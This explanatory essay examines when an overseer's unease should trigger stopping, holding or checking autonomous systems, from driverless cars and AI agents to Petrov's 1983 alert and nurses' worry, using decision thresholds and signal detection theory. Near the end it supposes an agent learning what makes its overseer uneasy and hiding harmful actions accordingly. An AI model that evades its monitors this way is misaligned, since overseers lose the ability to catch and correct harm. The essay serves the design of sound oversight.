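# When operator discomfort should trigger intervention in autonomous systems

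## What does it mean to stop a system because it feels wrong?

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and AI agents are a newer one. These agents are programs that use language models to write code, run commands or send messages for a user. An autonomous system usually has an overseer that watches it and can interrupt it. The overseer may be a person, such as a test driver or a programmer reading an agent's log, or an AI monitor, which is a classifier or second language model that reviews the agent's actions.

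Overseers interrupt for two sorts of reason. One is a stop rule, an explicit written condition under which they must interrupt the system, such as a speed limit or a list of forbidden commands. The other is discomfort: the operator feels that the system is doing something wrong but cannot yet name a rule it has broken. (An AI monitor that gives an action a high suspicion score without tying it to any rule is in much the same position, whether or not it feels anything.)

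The California Code of Regulations used to define a "disengagement" as a self-driving test car leaving autonomous mode either because of a detected failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. An engineer can check the car's logs for a failure, but the driver had to judge on the spot whether safety required taking control.

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used a language model to analyse 14,282 of these reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers had started more than 80% of the disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough to wait. Many of these takeovers had a reported cause beyond the driver's discomfort. Of the 7,761 driver-initiated cases that the analysis sorted by cause, it attributed 5,493 to faults in the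 driving system and 1,534 to the test driver, the category that covers the driver's own discomfort. But the manufacturers wrote the descriptions, so these faults are based on the companies' own accounts of what happened.

Anyone can inspect a stop rule beforehand, test it and predict when it will fire, but the rule covers only what its writers foresaw. A car can obey every speed limit while it drives into wet cement, and an agent with no access to the delete command can still erase a file's contents by overwriting it with nothing. An operator can feel uneasy about anything, but nobody can audit that unease in advance, because nobody can list what will bother a particular person on a particular day. Anthropic weighs a similar trade-off in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude AI models should behave: clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they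 often don't cover unforeseen situations, to which good judgement can adapt. Anthropic is writing about the model's conduct, not its overseer's, but the trade-off looks the same for both.

California has since moved towards the checkable trigger, under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only when it responds to a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. Drivers must still be ready to take over whenever safety requires it, so the change is to what companies count. This probably has a drawback, because a takeover that prevented a bad manoeuvre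 may no longer appear in the state's data if no malfunction can be identified.

### Three things people call discomfort

One problem with those old reports is that "uncomfortable" can mean several things. It can mean physical unease or dislike of the car's driving style, as when it brakes hard or follows the next car more closely than the rider would. It can mean that the operator cannot tell what the system is doing or why. It can also mean that the operator suspects a specific danger, such as the car failing to detect a cyclist.

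Incomprehension and suspicion bear on whether a system is wrong, but unease about its style only describes the rider's reaction. A rider feels the same jolt when a car brakes hard for a child as when it brakes hard for a plastic bag, so the jolt doesn't show whether the car is working properly. Incomprehension means that the operator expected one action and saw another, so either the system has erred or the operator lacks some information that the system has. Suspicion bears on this most directly because it amounts to a claim that somebody can check, such as that the car hasn't detected a cyclist.

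Riders can feel uncomfortable even when an autonomous vehicle makes no mistake. In *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su and Jia (2024) put 20 people in a moving simulator for 27 short rides and had them press a button harder the more uncomfortable they felt. In two of the rides, the car turned across a pedestrian's path and correctly stopped to give way, but discomfort still jumped. It also stayed mildly raised while the car cruised at 55 mph on a highway, apparently because that felt too slow. Lane changes to the right bothered people more than lane changes to the left (this was true of 11 of the 12 riders who showed a clear difference), probably because the riders sat on the left and could see less of the traffic on the right. A "gentle" driving style caused discomfort about as often as an "aggressive" one.

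The button recorded every kind of discomfort as a single number, so the kinds are hard to distinguish. Su and Jia suggest that the riders may have feared hitting the pedestrian because the car reacted late, which would be suspicion rather than unease. The riders were also passengers with no duty to intervene. Still, a test driver who took over at every such spike in discomfort would have interrupted a car that was correctly giving way.

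Knowing the reason for a manoeuvre changes how people react to it. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which riders preferred gentle braking but accepted harder braking once they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. In the paper's own study, 27 people over 60 rode through Delft in a van that they believed was driving itself, though a hidden person was driving. Some of them felt physically uncomfortable but psychologically at ease on the same ride.

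### What an overseer can do about it

Stopping is only one of several responses, and often not the best. The overseer can ask the agent, or someone who knows the task, a question while the work continues. They can hold the system, which pauses it temporarily and keeps the work intact while they check. They can correct the system by giving it a new instruction and leaving it in charge. They can take over and do the work themselves, or halt the run, after which someone must restart the work or abandon it. They can also do nothing, which is sometimes a good choice because some agents are capable of self-recovery, correcting their own errors without outside help.

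Which of these options are available depends on the setting. An operator can usually pause a coding agent for an hour with little harm, but can't do the same with a car in the fast lane.

How often people intervene depends on how they supervise the system as well as on how much goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each step before it happens, so they have little left to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

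Whatever the response, it lands in one of four places:

| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| System is acting wrongly | Hit | Miss |
| System is acting correctly | False alarm | Correct pass |

"False alarm" also covers a warning that calls for an unwarranted intervention. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how bad each error is and on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful, with or without a warning sign.

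Real records rarely fill the whole table. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* describes an early Google report that listed 69 disengagements test drivers had started for safety reasons. According to Google, 13 of those takeovers kept the car from touching another object. If a hit means preventing contact, the drivers had 13 hits and 56 false alarms. That test is harsh, though, since a car that drifts over a lane line with nobody near is also doing something wrong. The records also lack the data for the table's right-hand column. Misses appear in collision reports, if anywhere, and nobody logs the thousands of moments when a driver was right not to take over.

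### Trust that fits the machine

Whether an operator feels discomfort depends heavily on trust. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified how people deal with automation, and researchers still use their terms. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it could help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how that affects the people who remain in it. They argue that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often happen because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored the base rate.

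Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In their example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

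They also describe resolution, which gets less attention than calibration but matters at least as much here. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's ability changes a lot. For example, a driver might trust a car about the right amount on average, but equally in sunshine and in snow. The driver's trust looks well calibrated, but the driver will feel no more discomfort on the day it is needed than on any other.

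Misuse tends to produce misses, and disuse tends to produce false alarms. Misuse often results from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Many experiments have studied this bias. Stanislav Petrov, a well-known overseer of an automated system, avoided it.

### The Petrov case

In September 1983 Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel at the command centre near Moscow that ran Oko, the Soviet satellite network for detecting American missile launches. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time tuning Oko's software and worked 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with it. The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

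Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren went off and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile on its way from the United States, then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and the protocol required him to decide based on the computer readouts. Less than five minutes after the alert began, according to The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), he decided that the launch reports were false and told his superiors so. A satellite had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

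The terms are easy to confuse here. The computer's missile warning was a false alarm, but Petrov was overseeing the warning system and overrode it when it was wrong, so his intervention was a hit.

Petrov was afraid. He told the Sun Journal in 2004 that he had "legs of cotton" and was in a stupor, and he told the BBC that for a while he couldn't move. His fear didn't indicate whether the satellite was working, since a real attack would have frightened him just as much. The "funny feeling in my gut" that he described to The Washington Post is closer to the kind of discomfort that matters for oversight. It didn't make him confident, and he put himself at "only 50/50" in an interview carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*.

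He gave his reasons in interviews a decade or more after the event. There is no log to check them against, because he was holding a phone and an intercom and wrote nothing down. His best reason was that the system reported only five missiles, when his training had taught him to expect a massive first strike. That sign has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it appears many times more often when the system is acting wrongly than when it is acting correctly. He also knew that the system was "raw", which was a sound reason to expect faults. The ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weaker evidence, because radar can't see over the horizon and would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did.

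Petrov's interviews also conflict. He was "drenched in sweat" in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* and "not sweating" in the Sun Journal. More seriously, in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) he insists that he acted more on gut feeling than on logic and had told himself he would not be the cause of a third world war. In The Times of Israel he denies having had time for any such thought, saying "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." Perhaps the feeling came from knowledge of the system that he could not yet put into words. Chatham House leans towards this view, describing his intuition as guided by experience of patchy early-warning systems. It is just as possible that he assembled the reasons afterwards, and no one can now tell which happened.

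He probably did not save the world that night, either. The alert had already gone to the general staff automatically. For *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Korducki (2025) interviewed Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who says nobody would have launched anything on that information. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command and then waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig still thinks the decision took courage.

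Petrov was admirable, but his case offers almost no evidence for trusting one's gut. An officer who dismissed every alert out of laziness would have done just as well that night. False alarms were relatively common, by Podvig's account, and the American attack never came, so dismissing every alert would have been the right call throughout the Cold War, though it would have failed in a real attack. We could tell Petrov's judgement apart from that policy only if he had also faced a real attack.

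## How likely must harm be before stopping is worth it?

An overseer can be right to stop an action that is probably fine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of how doctors make similar choices. They may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious patch on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy. The required certainty depends on how bad each mistake would be. An overseer who knows how bad it would be to stop a safe action, and how bad it would be to allow a harmful one, can calculate how likely harm must be before stopping is worth it.

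### The threshold

Suppose an agent is about to act and the overseer thinks the action is harmful with probability p. For now the overseer has only two options: let the action proceed, or stop it by halting the run or taking over. Letting a harmful action through causes a loss L. Stopping a correct one costs C, which covers the lost work, the delay and the overseer's time. (Strictly, L is how much worse things turn out after a miss than after a hit, so if stopping a harmful action is itself expensive, L is smaller.)

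Letting the action proceed has an expected cost of pL. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the overseer pays C only if the action was correct. Stopping is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the overseer should stop when

p > C/(C + L).

If failing to stop a harmful action is as bad as stopping a harmless one, stopping is worth it when the probability of harm is above 50%. If failing to stop is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

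Pauker and Kassirer introduced an equivalent threshold to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents it as the rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

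They also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. A test driver could easily make this mistake. If p is the chance that the car is drifting out of its lane by mistake, then L should be the average loss from such drifts, most of which hit nothing. If p is the chance of a collision, L should be the loss from a collision. Multiplying the chance of a collision by the average loss from a drift would discount for the harmless drifts twice and make taking over look less worthwhile than it is.

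### Turning a feeling into a probability

An overseer who feels uneasy doesn't usually have a value for p. Bayes' rule gives one, if the overseer knows the base rate and the likelihood ratio of the feeling. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. In this form it is one multiplication:

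odds of harm after the sign = odds of harm before the sign × likelihood ratio.

If b is the base rate, the odds before the sign are b/(1 − b).

The threshold is simpler in odds too. Dividing both sides of pL > (1 − p)C by (1 − p)L shows that stopping is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed C/L. Combining this with Bayes' rule, the overseer should stop when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b)/b) × (C/L).

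The overseer needs strong evidence when harm is rare, because (1 − b)/b is large, but weaker evidence is enough if a miss is much worse than a needless stop, because C/L is then small.

This is a standard result of signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the early 1950s to pick out electronic signals from noise. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) applied the theory to human perception to separate what people can sense from how they decide to answer.

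Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same formula and applies it to airport baggage screeners. A false alarm means a second search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could mean a bomb on a plane, so C/L is tiny. But hardly any bags contain bombs, so (1 − b)/b is enormous. The low C/L favours stopping a bag on slight suspicion, while the low base rate favours letting it through, so the screener has to weigh one against the other.

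### A worked example

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an operator feels discomfort at 60% of harmful actions and 3% of correct ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20. The odds of harm are 1 to 999 before the operator feels discomfort and 20 to 999 afterwards, so p, the probability of harm, is about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but researchers have measured real likelihood ratios for nurses' worry about patients.

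Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, and the operator feels discomfort at 60 of them. The operator also feels discomfort at 2,997 of the 99,900 correct actions. Only 60 of the 3,057 actions that cause discomfort, or about 2%, are harmful.

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. The operator should stop at each discomfort, although about 98% of those stops will be false alarms. If a miss costs only 10 times as much, the threshold is about 9% and the operator should let the action proceed. The break-even point is a loss of about 50C. Over 100,000 actions, the total costs come to:

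| Policy | L = 100C | L = 10C |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 10,000C | 1,000C |
| Stop at every discomfort | 6,997C | 3,397C |
| Stop every action | 99,900C | 99,900C |

The operator has the same feelings in both columns. Acting on them cuts the total cost by 30% when a miss costs 100C but more than triples it when a miss costs 10C. So we can't tell from false alarms alone whether an operator is stopping too often, because we also need to know what the misses would have cost.

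The operator's calm is also informative, but only slightly. When the operator feels no discomfort, the chance of harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400.

### Why rare harms make poor alarms

Whether the same discomfort justifies stopping can depend on the base rate of harm. If one action in 100 were harmful, discomfort would raise p to about 17%, and stopping would be right even if the loss from a miss were only 10C. If one in 10,000 were harmful, discomfort would raise p to only about 0.2%, and stopping would be wrong even if that loss were 100C.

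Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a collision-warning system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. For example, if an alarm sounded in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, and one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 1% of its warnings would be true. They add that drivers dislike false warnings, which can make the alarms even less effective.

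Doctors get around this partly by choosing whom to test. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever belongs to a group in which the disease is far more common than in the general population, so a positive result is more likely to be correct. Overseers can do something similar. An agent that is deleting files on a live server is probably more likely to do harm than one that is reading documentation, so the same unease deserves more weight in the first case. The relevant base rate is the one for similar actions, and an average over everything the agent does can be badly misleading.

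### Sensitivity and criterion

Discomfort comes in degrees, although so far we have treated it as either present or absent. Signal detection theory treats the strength of the evidence of harm as a number that varies between occasions. Harmful actions tend to produce higher numbers than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. An operator's sensitivity is how far apart the ranges lie, and their criterion is how strong the evidence must be before they intervene. In the simplest version, the numbers for each kind of action follow a bell curve, both curves have the same width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations.

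Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the distinction with two imaginary people in a memory test, who must say whether they have seen each face before. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. The first scores 84% overall and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, which means their memories are equally good. The second person scores lower because they say "old" on weaker evidence.

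An operator who raises many false alarms may be bad at telling harmful actions from correct ones, or may be good at it and quick to act. Managers can ask operators to be more certain of harm before intervening, but this will lead to more misses as well as fewer false alarms. In a breast screening illustration from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who calls for follow-up at a 5% chance of cancer catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches another 15 cancers and flags another 30 healthy women. The radiologist would need better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

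The operator in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.1. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the likelihood ratio of 20 is an average over all the doubts this operator acts on, from faint doubt to near certainty, and the faintest have a ratio of only about 6. When a miss costs 100C, stopping requires a ratio of about 10, so the operator should ignore the faintest doubts. The best criterion would catch about 50% of harmful actions instead of 60% and stop 1.6% of correct ones instead of 3%. The total cost would fall from 6,997C to about 6,640C, a reduction of only about 5%.

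When the loss from a miss is 10C, the required ratio is about 100. Very strong discomfort can still reach it, so an operator who can tell strong discomfort from mild shouldn't let everything through. Stopping only when discomfort is strongest would catch about 14% of harmful actions and bring the total loss to roughly 925C, slightly less than the 1,000C from never stopping.

People probably can't set their criterion this precisely. According to Swets and colleagues, decision-makers in practice require ratios between about 1/5 and 5, well short of the 10 or 100 needed here. Landy notes evidence that people choose their criterion poorly when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

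### What a hold is worth

The comparison changes if the overseer can put the agent on hold and check the action. Suppose a hold causes a loss of k and reveals for certain whether the action is harmful. The overseer then stops a harmful action and lets a correct one resume, so the total loss is k either way. Holding is better than letting the action proceed when k < pL and better than stopping it when k < (1 − p)C, so it is the best choice when k is below both.

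In the worked example, the expected loss from stopping after discomfort, (1 − p)C, is 0.98C. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the expected loss from continuing, pL, is 1.96C. A hold is then best if its loss is less than 0.98C, which is true of almost any hold that is less bad than a needless stop. If a miss is 10 times as bad, pL is about 0.2C, so the hold's loss must be less than that.

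A hold that costs 0.1C meets both conditions. Over 100,000 actions, holding at every discomfort would cost about 4,306C when a miss costs 100C, compared with 6,997C for stopping. When a miss costs 10C, holding would cost about 706C, compared with 1,000C for never intervening. A hold can therefore be worthwhile even when discomfort is far too weak to justify stopping.

When a hold is available, the overseer has two thresholds instead of one. The overseer should let the action proceed when p is below k/L, stop it when p is above 1 − k/C, and hold it in between. If the hold costs 0.1C and L is 100C, holding is the best choice for any p between 0.1% and 90%. When a hold costs much less than C, discomfort alone will rarely justify stopping the action outright.

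*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this trade-off for AI agents that carry out many steps in a row. In the model, an error at one step spoils every later step, so a late check means a longer search for the mistake and more work to redo, while constant checking wastes the user's time. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. In one five-step example, once the first step is done, the algorithm schedules checks after the second and third steps, then lets the last two run without a check between them.

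In a test of the approach, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. However, the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever it got wrong. For an agent that can send emails or delete data, the model would need an added loss for irreversible errors, which would favour checking before those steps.

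### Imperfect checks and harmful pauses

In practice, checks don't always reveal errors. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people supervised real agents across 40 trials and failed to identify an error in five. In three of those five, they noticed that something had gone wrong but overlooked where the error began because they expected the agent to correct itself.

Suppose a check catches a share s of harmful actions and wrongly condemns a share f of correct ones. The expected cost of a hold is then

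k + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fC,

where the added terms are the harmful actions that pass the check and the correct ones that fail it. If the check catches 90% of harmful actions and condemns 5% of correct ones, the most that a hold can cost and still be the best choice falls from 0.98C to about 0.74C when a miss costs 100C. When a miss costs 10C, it falls from about 0.2C to about 0.13C.

A weaker check can be useless. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* argues that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. If a check catches only half of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, p is still about 1.04% after discomfort and a clean result. When the loss from a miss is 100C, that is above the 0.99% threshold, so the operator should stop regardless of the result and might as well skip the check.

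Pausing can also do damage. It can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane, and it may leave a half-changed database unusable until the agent resumes. If pausing a correct action does damage D, the expected loss from a hold is k + (1 − p)D even with a perfect check. When D is as large as C, a hold can't beat stopping. When a miss causes a loss of 10C, a hold stops being worthwhile once D passes about 0.2C, even if k is zero. If the harm continues during the pause, as when a hold doesn't cut off a leak of private data, the overseer must add that loss as well.

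### What the model leaves out

The overseer rarely knows the base rate of harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's accuracy on benchmarks and updating the estimate with each success or failure. This should work for common errors, but rare harms take a long time to show up. An agent that does harm once in 500 actions has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 actions without doing any. However, with a likelihood ratio of 20 and a loss of 100C from a miss, the overseer only needs to know whether the base rate is above about 1 in 2,000, not its exact value.

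Some losses, such as a death or a breach of someone's privacy, are hard to value in money. But the formula needs only the ratio of L to C, which is easier to judge than either amount. At p = 2%, for example, stopping makes sense if a miss would be at least 50 times as bad as a needless stop, and people can often judge whether it would be without putting a monetary value on either. This doesn't work if someone insists that a loss is infinitely bad. The threshold is then zero, so the overseer should stop every action that has any chance of causing that loss, which leaves little point in running the agent.

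Overseers' errors can also be correlated. Suppose two overseers both feel discomfort, and each one's discomfort has a likelihood ratio of 20. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 400 and p rises to about 29%, enough to justify stopping even when the loss from a miss is only 10C. If both are reacting to the same odd line in the same log, the second overseer adds no evidence and p stays at 2%. Real pairs will usually fall in between. An AI monitor built on the same language model as the agent may well miss the same problems, so its approval is weaker evidence than its general accuracy would suggest.

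The likelihood ratio isn't fixed either. Operators who get mostly false alarms may start to ignore their own unease. An agent might also learn what makes its overseer uneasy and avoid it while still causing harm. If that cut the share of harmful actions that cause discomfort from 60% to 6%, while correct actions still caused it 3% of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2 and p after discomfort would be about 0.2%. Stopping would no longer be worthwhile even when the loss from a miss is 100C. An overseer who kept using the old ratio would keep making needless stops while nearly all the harmful actions went through.

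## Does a feeling that something is wrong carry information?

The worked example assumed that discomfort has a likelihood ratio of 20. Hospitals are probably the best place to check whether real discomfort comes close to that, because many of them treat a nurse's worry as an official reason to call for help.

Nurses on an ordinary ward regularly measure vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and an early warning score combines these into one number. When the number passes a set threshold, the nurse calls a rapid response team, clinicians who treat patients who suddenly get worse. The threshold works much like a stop rule. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) explain in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that hospitals treat nurses' worry differently. Some let a nurse call the team on worry alone, some count worry only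 alongside abnormal vital signs, and others do not count it.

Because nurses assess patients rather than machines, their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a test driver or a programmer would be. A nurse can look at a patient and talk to them, while the overseer of an AI agent often has only a log. Calling a doctor to the bedside is also a mild intervention, closer to a hold than a halt, since the patient's care continues. But hospitals have large records of what people felt before anyone knew the outcome, and such records are rare elsewhere.

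### How much nurses' worry predicts

In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses at the Mayo Clinic scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again whenever it changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse didn't think the patient was deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) on four wards.

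A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. (The paper's discussion section gives 40.4 for scores of 3 and above, but the results section gives it for a score of 4 alone.) The 20 in the worked example was therefore plausible, at least for nurses.

Transfers were so rare, though, that they remained unlikely even when worry was strongest. The daily risk rose from 0.15% to 5.8% after a score of 4, so about 94% of those scores were not followed by a transfer. By the threshold formula, moving these patients to intensive care on worry alone would make sense only if failing to move a patient who needed it were at least 16 times as bad as moving one who didn't. Sending a doctor to check on them is a much smaller step and needs much less justification.

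Transfer to intensive care is also a narrow test of whether the nurse was right. Three reviewers who didn't know the scores went through the records of 492 events in which a nurse either scored a patient 3 or 4, or scored them 2 and asked for a bedside visit. In 77% of the events, at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The nurse's worry was therefore usually a good reason for someone to come and look, even though it usually wasn't followed by a transfer to intensive care.

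These figures may overstate the nurses' accuracy. A nurse's worry can itself lead to a transfer, because nurses called a doctor or other provider in 97% of cases when their score rose to 3 and 98% when it rose to 4. The score wasn't in the patient's record for doctors to see, but they still heard from a worried nurse by phone. The reviewers also looked only at events that nurses had flagged, so we can't tell from the 77% how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

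The nurses also knew their patients' vital signs, so their worry wasn't pure intuition, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues had no way to separate hunches from reasoned conclusions. Worry did better than most published early warning scores on one measure of overall accuracy, but the researchers didn't calculate those scores for the same patients.

Worry can also lead to treatment early enough to prevent the decline that would have shown it was justified. In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 rapid response calls at a hospital in São Paulo. Worry alone prompted 27% of the calls, and 40% of those patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone prompted the call. Gentil and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because worried nurses call early, so treatment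 keeps some patients out of intensive care, though the simplest reading is that worry is a somewhat weaker sign than abnormal vital signs.

When a nurse was worried and the vital signs were also abnormal, only 37% of patients went to intensive care, although two signs of trouble ought to be worse than one. This favours their reading but isn't conclusive, because the study includes only patients for whom somebody called the team. Still, calls made out of worry led to drug treatment for about three-quarters of patients, much the same share as calls for abnormal vital signs.

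### What the nurses are noticing

Douw and colleagues collected the signs behind nurses' worry from 18 studies and condensed them into a list of 37, sorted into 10 groups. Most are things a nurse can describe, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin, restlessness or new pain. One group is knowing that something is wrong without being able to give a reason. Worry often began with changes in vital signs that were too small to meet the written criteria for a call.

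In interviews, nurses talked about gut feelings and a look in the patient's eyes, but neither appeared in the studies of actual calls made out of worry. Nurses may wait to call until they can name a sign, or they may give the most respectable reason they have.

A feeling that something is wrong may be based on real evidence even when the person can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers then went through particular cases with them and found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

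### Martha's Rule

England now gives patients and their families an official way to act on worry too. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began to pilot in 2024, patients, relatives and staff can request an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

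People made 13,481 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). About a third concerned acute deterioration, but the share was 60% for calls from staff, 29% for calls from families and 20% for calls from patients. Families still made more deterioration calls than staff, 2,814 against 1,153, because they made five times as many calls overall.

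The gap doesn't necessarily mean that relatives have worse instincts. Staff can deal with most of their worries through ordinary channels, so they use Martha's Rule only when colleagues haven't acted. A nurse who goes over a colleague's head may also wait until the case is strong, partly for fear of raising a false alarm. In signal detection terms, staff may have a stricter criterion. Patients have to be well enough to call, which rules out some of the sickest. Of the calls that didn't concern deterioration, some 37% raised another clinical problem, such as a delayed investigation or a mistake with medication.

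NHS England's figures also show how worry compares with early warning scores. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls that concerned acute deterioration. In 81% of these cases, the score would not have triggered escalation. Of those low-scoring patients, 14% then moved to intensive care or another form of specialist care, and 55% had some other change in treatment. For patients whose scores would have triggered escalation, the figures were 21% and 62%. The low-scoring patients were probably somewhat less ill, but most of them still needed a change in care.

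We can't infer from these calls that early warning scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. When a score crosses the threshold, staff normally respond and the family has no reason to call, so the calls over-represent patients whose scores looked fine. The comparison also excludes every call that turned out not to concern deterioration, which removes most of the false alarms. And since nobody counted the patients who caused no worry, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. NHS England advises caution and says it didn't release the data for statistical comparisons of this kind.

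Still, over ten months, 1,248 calls about patients with unremarkable scores ended in a transfer or a change of treatment. Some of those transfers and treatment changes would have happened anyway, though perhaps later.

The absence of a call is less informative, because some patients about whom nobody called may have been just as ill. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* summarises an interim evaluation that found barriers for isolated patients, older adults and people with cognitive impairments or language difficulties, among others.

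### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The evidence from doctors who treat children is more mixed. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, 2012) asked doctors in Flanders to record two separate judgements about 3,890 sick children. One was their clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on history and examination. The other was any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why.

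The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of the six and with 44 of the children who had no such infection, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Acting on every gut feeling could therefore have caught two of the six missed cases, with 44 false alarms, or 22 for each case caught. That is worthwhile if missing a serious infection is more than 22 times as bad as an unnecessary check, which it surely is when the check is a second opinion. But two cases are very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.

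One of the strongest triggers of a doctor's gut feeling was the parents' concern that the illness was unlike any the child had had before. So when both are worried, the doctor's worry may come partly from the parents and not be an independent sign.

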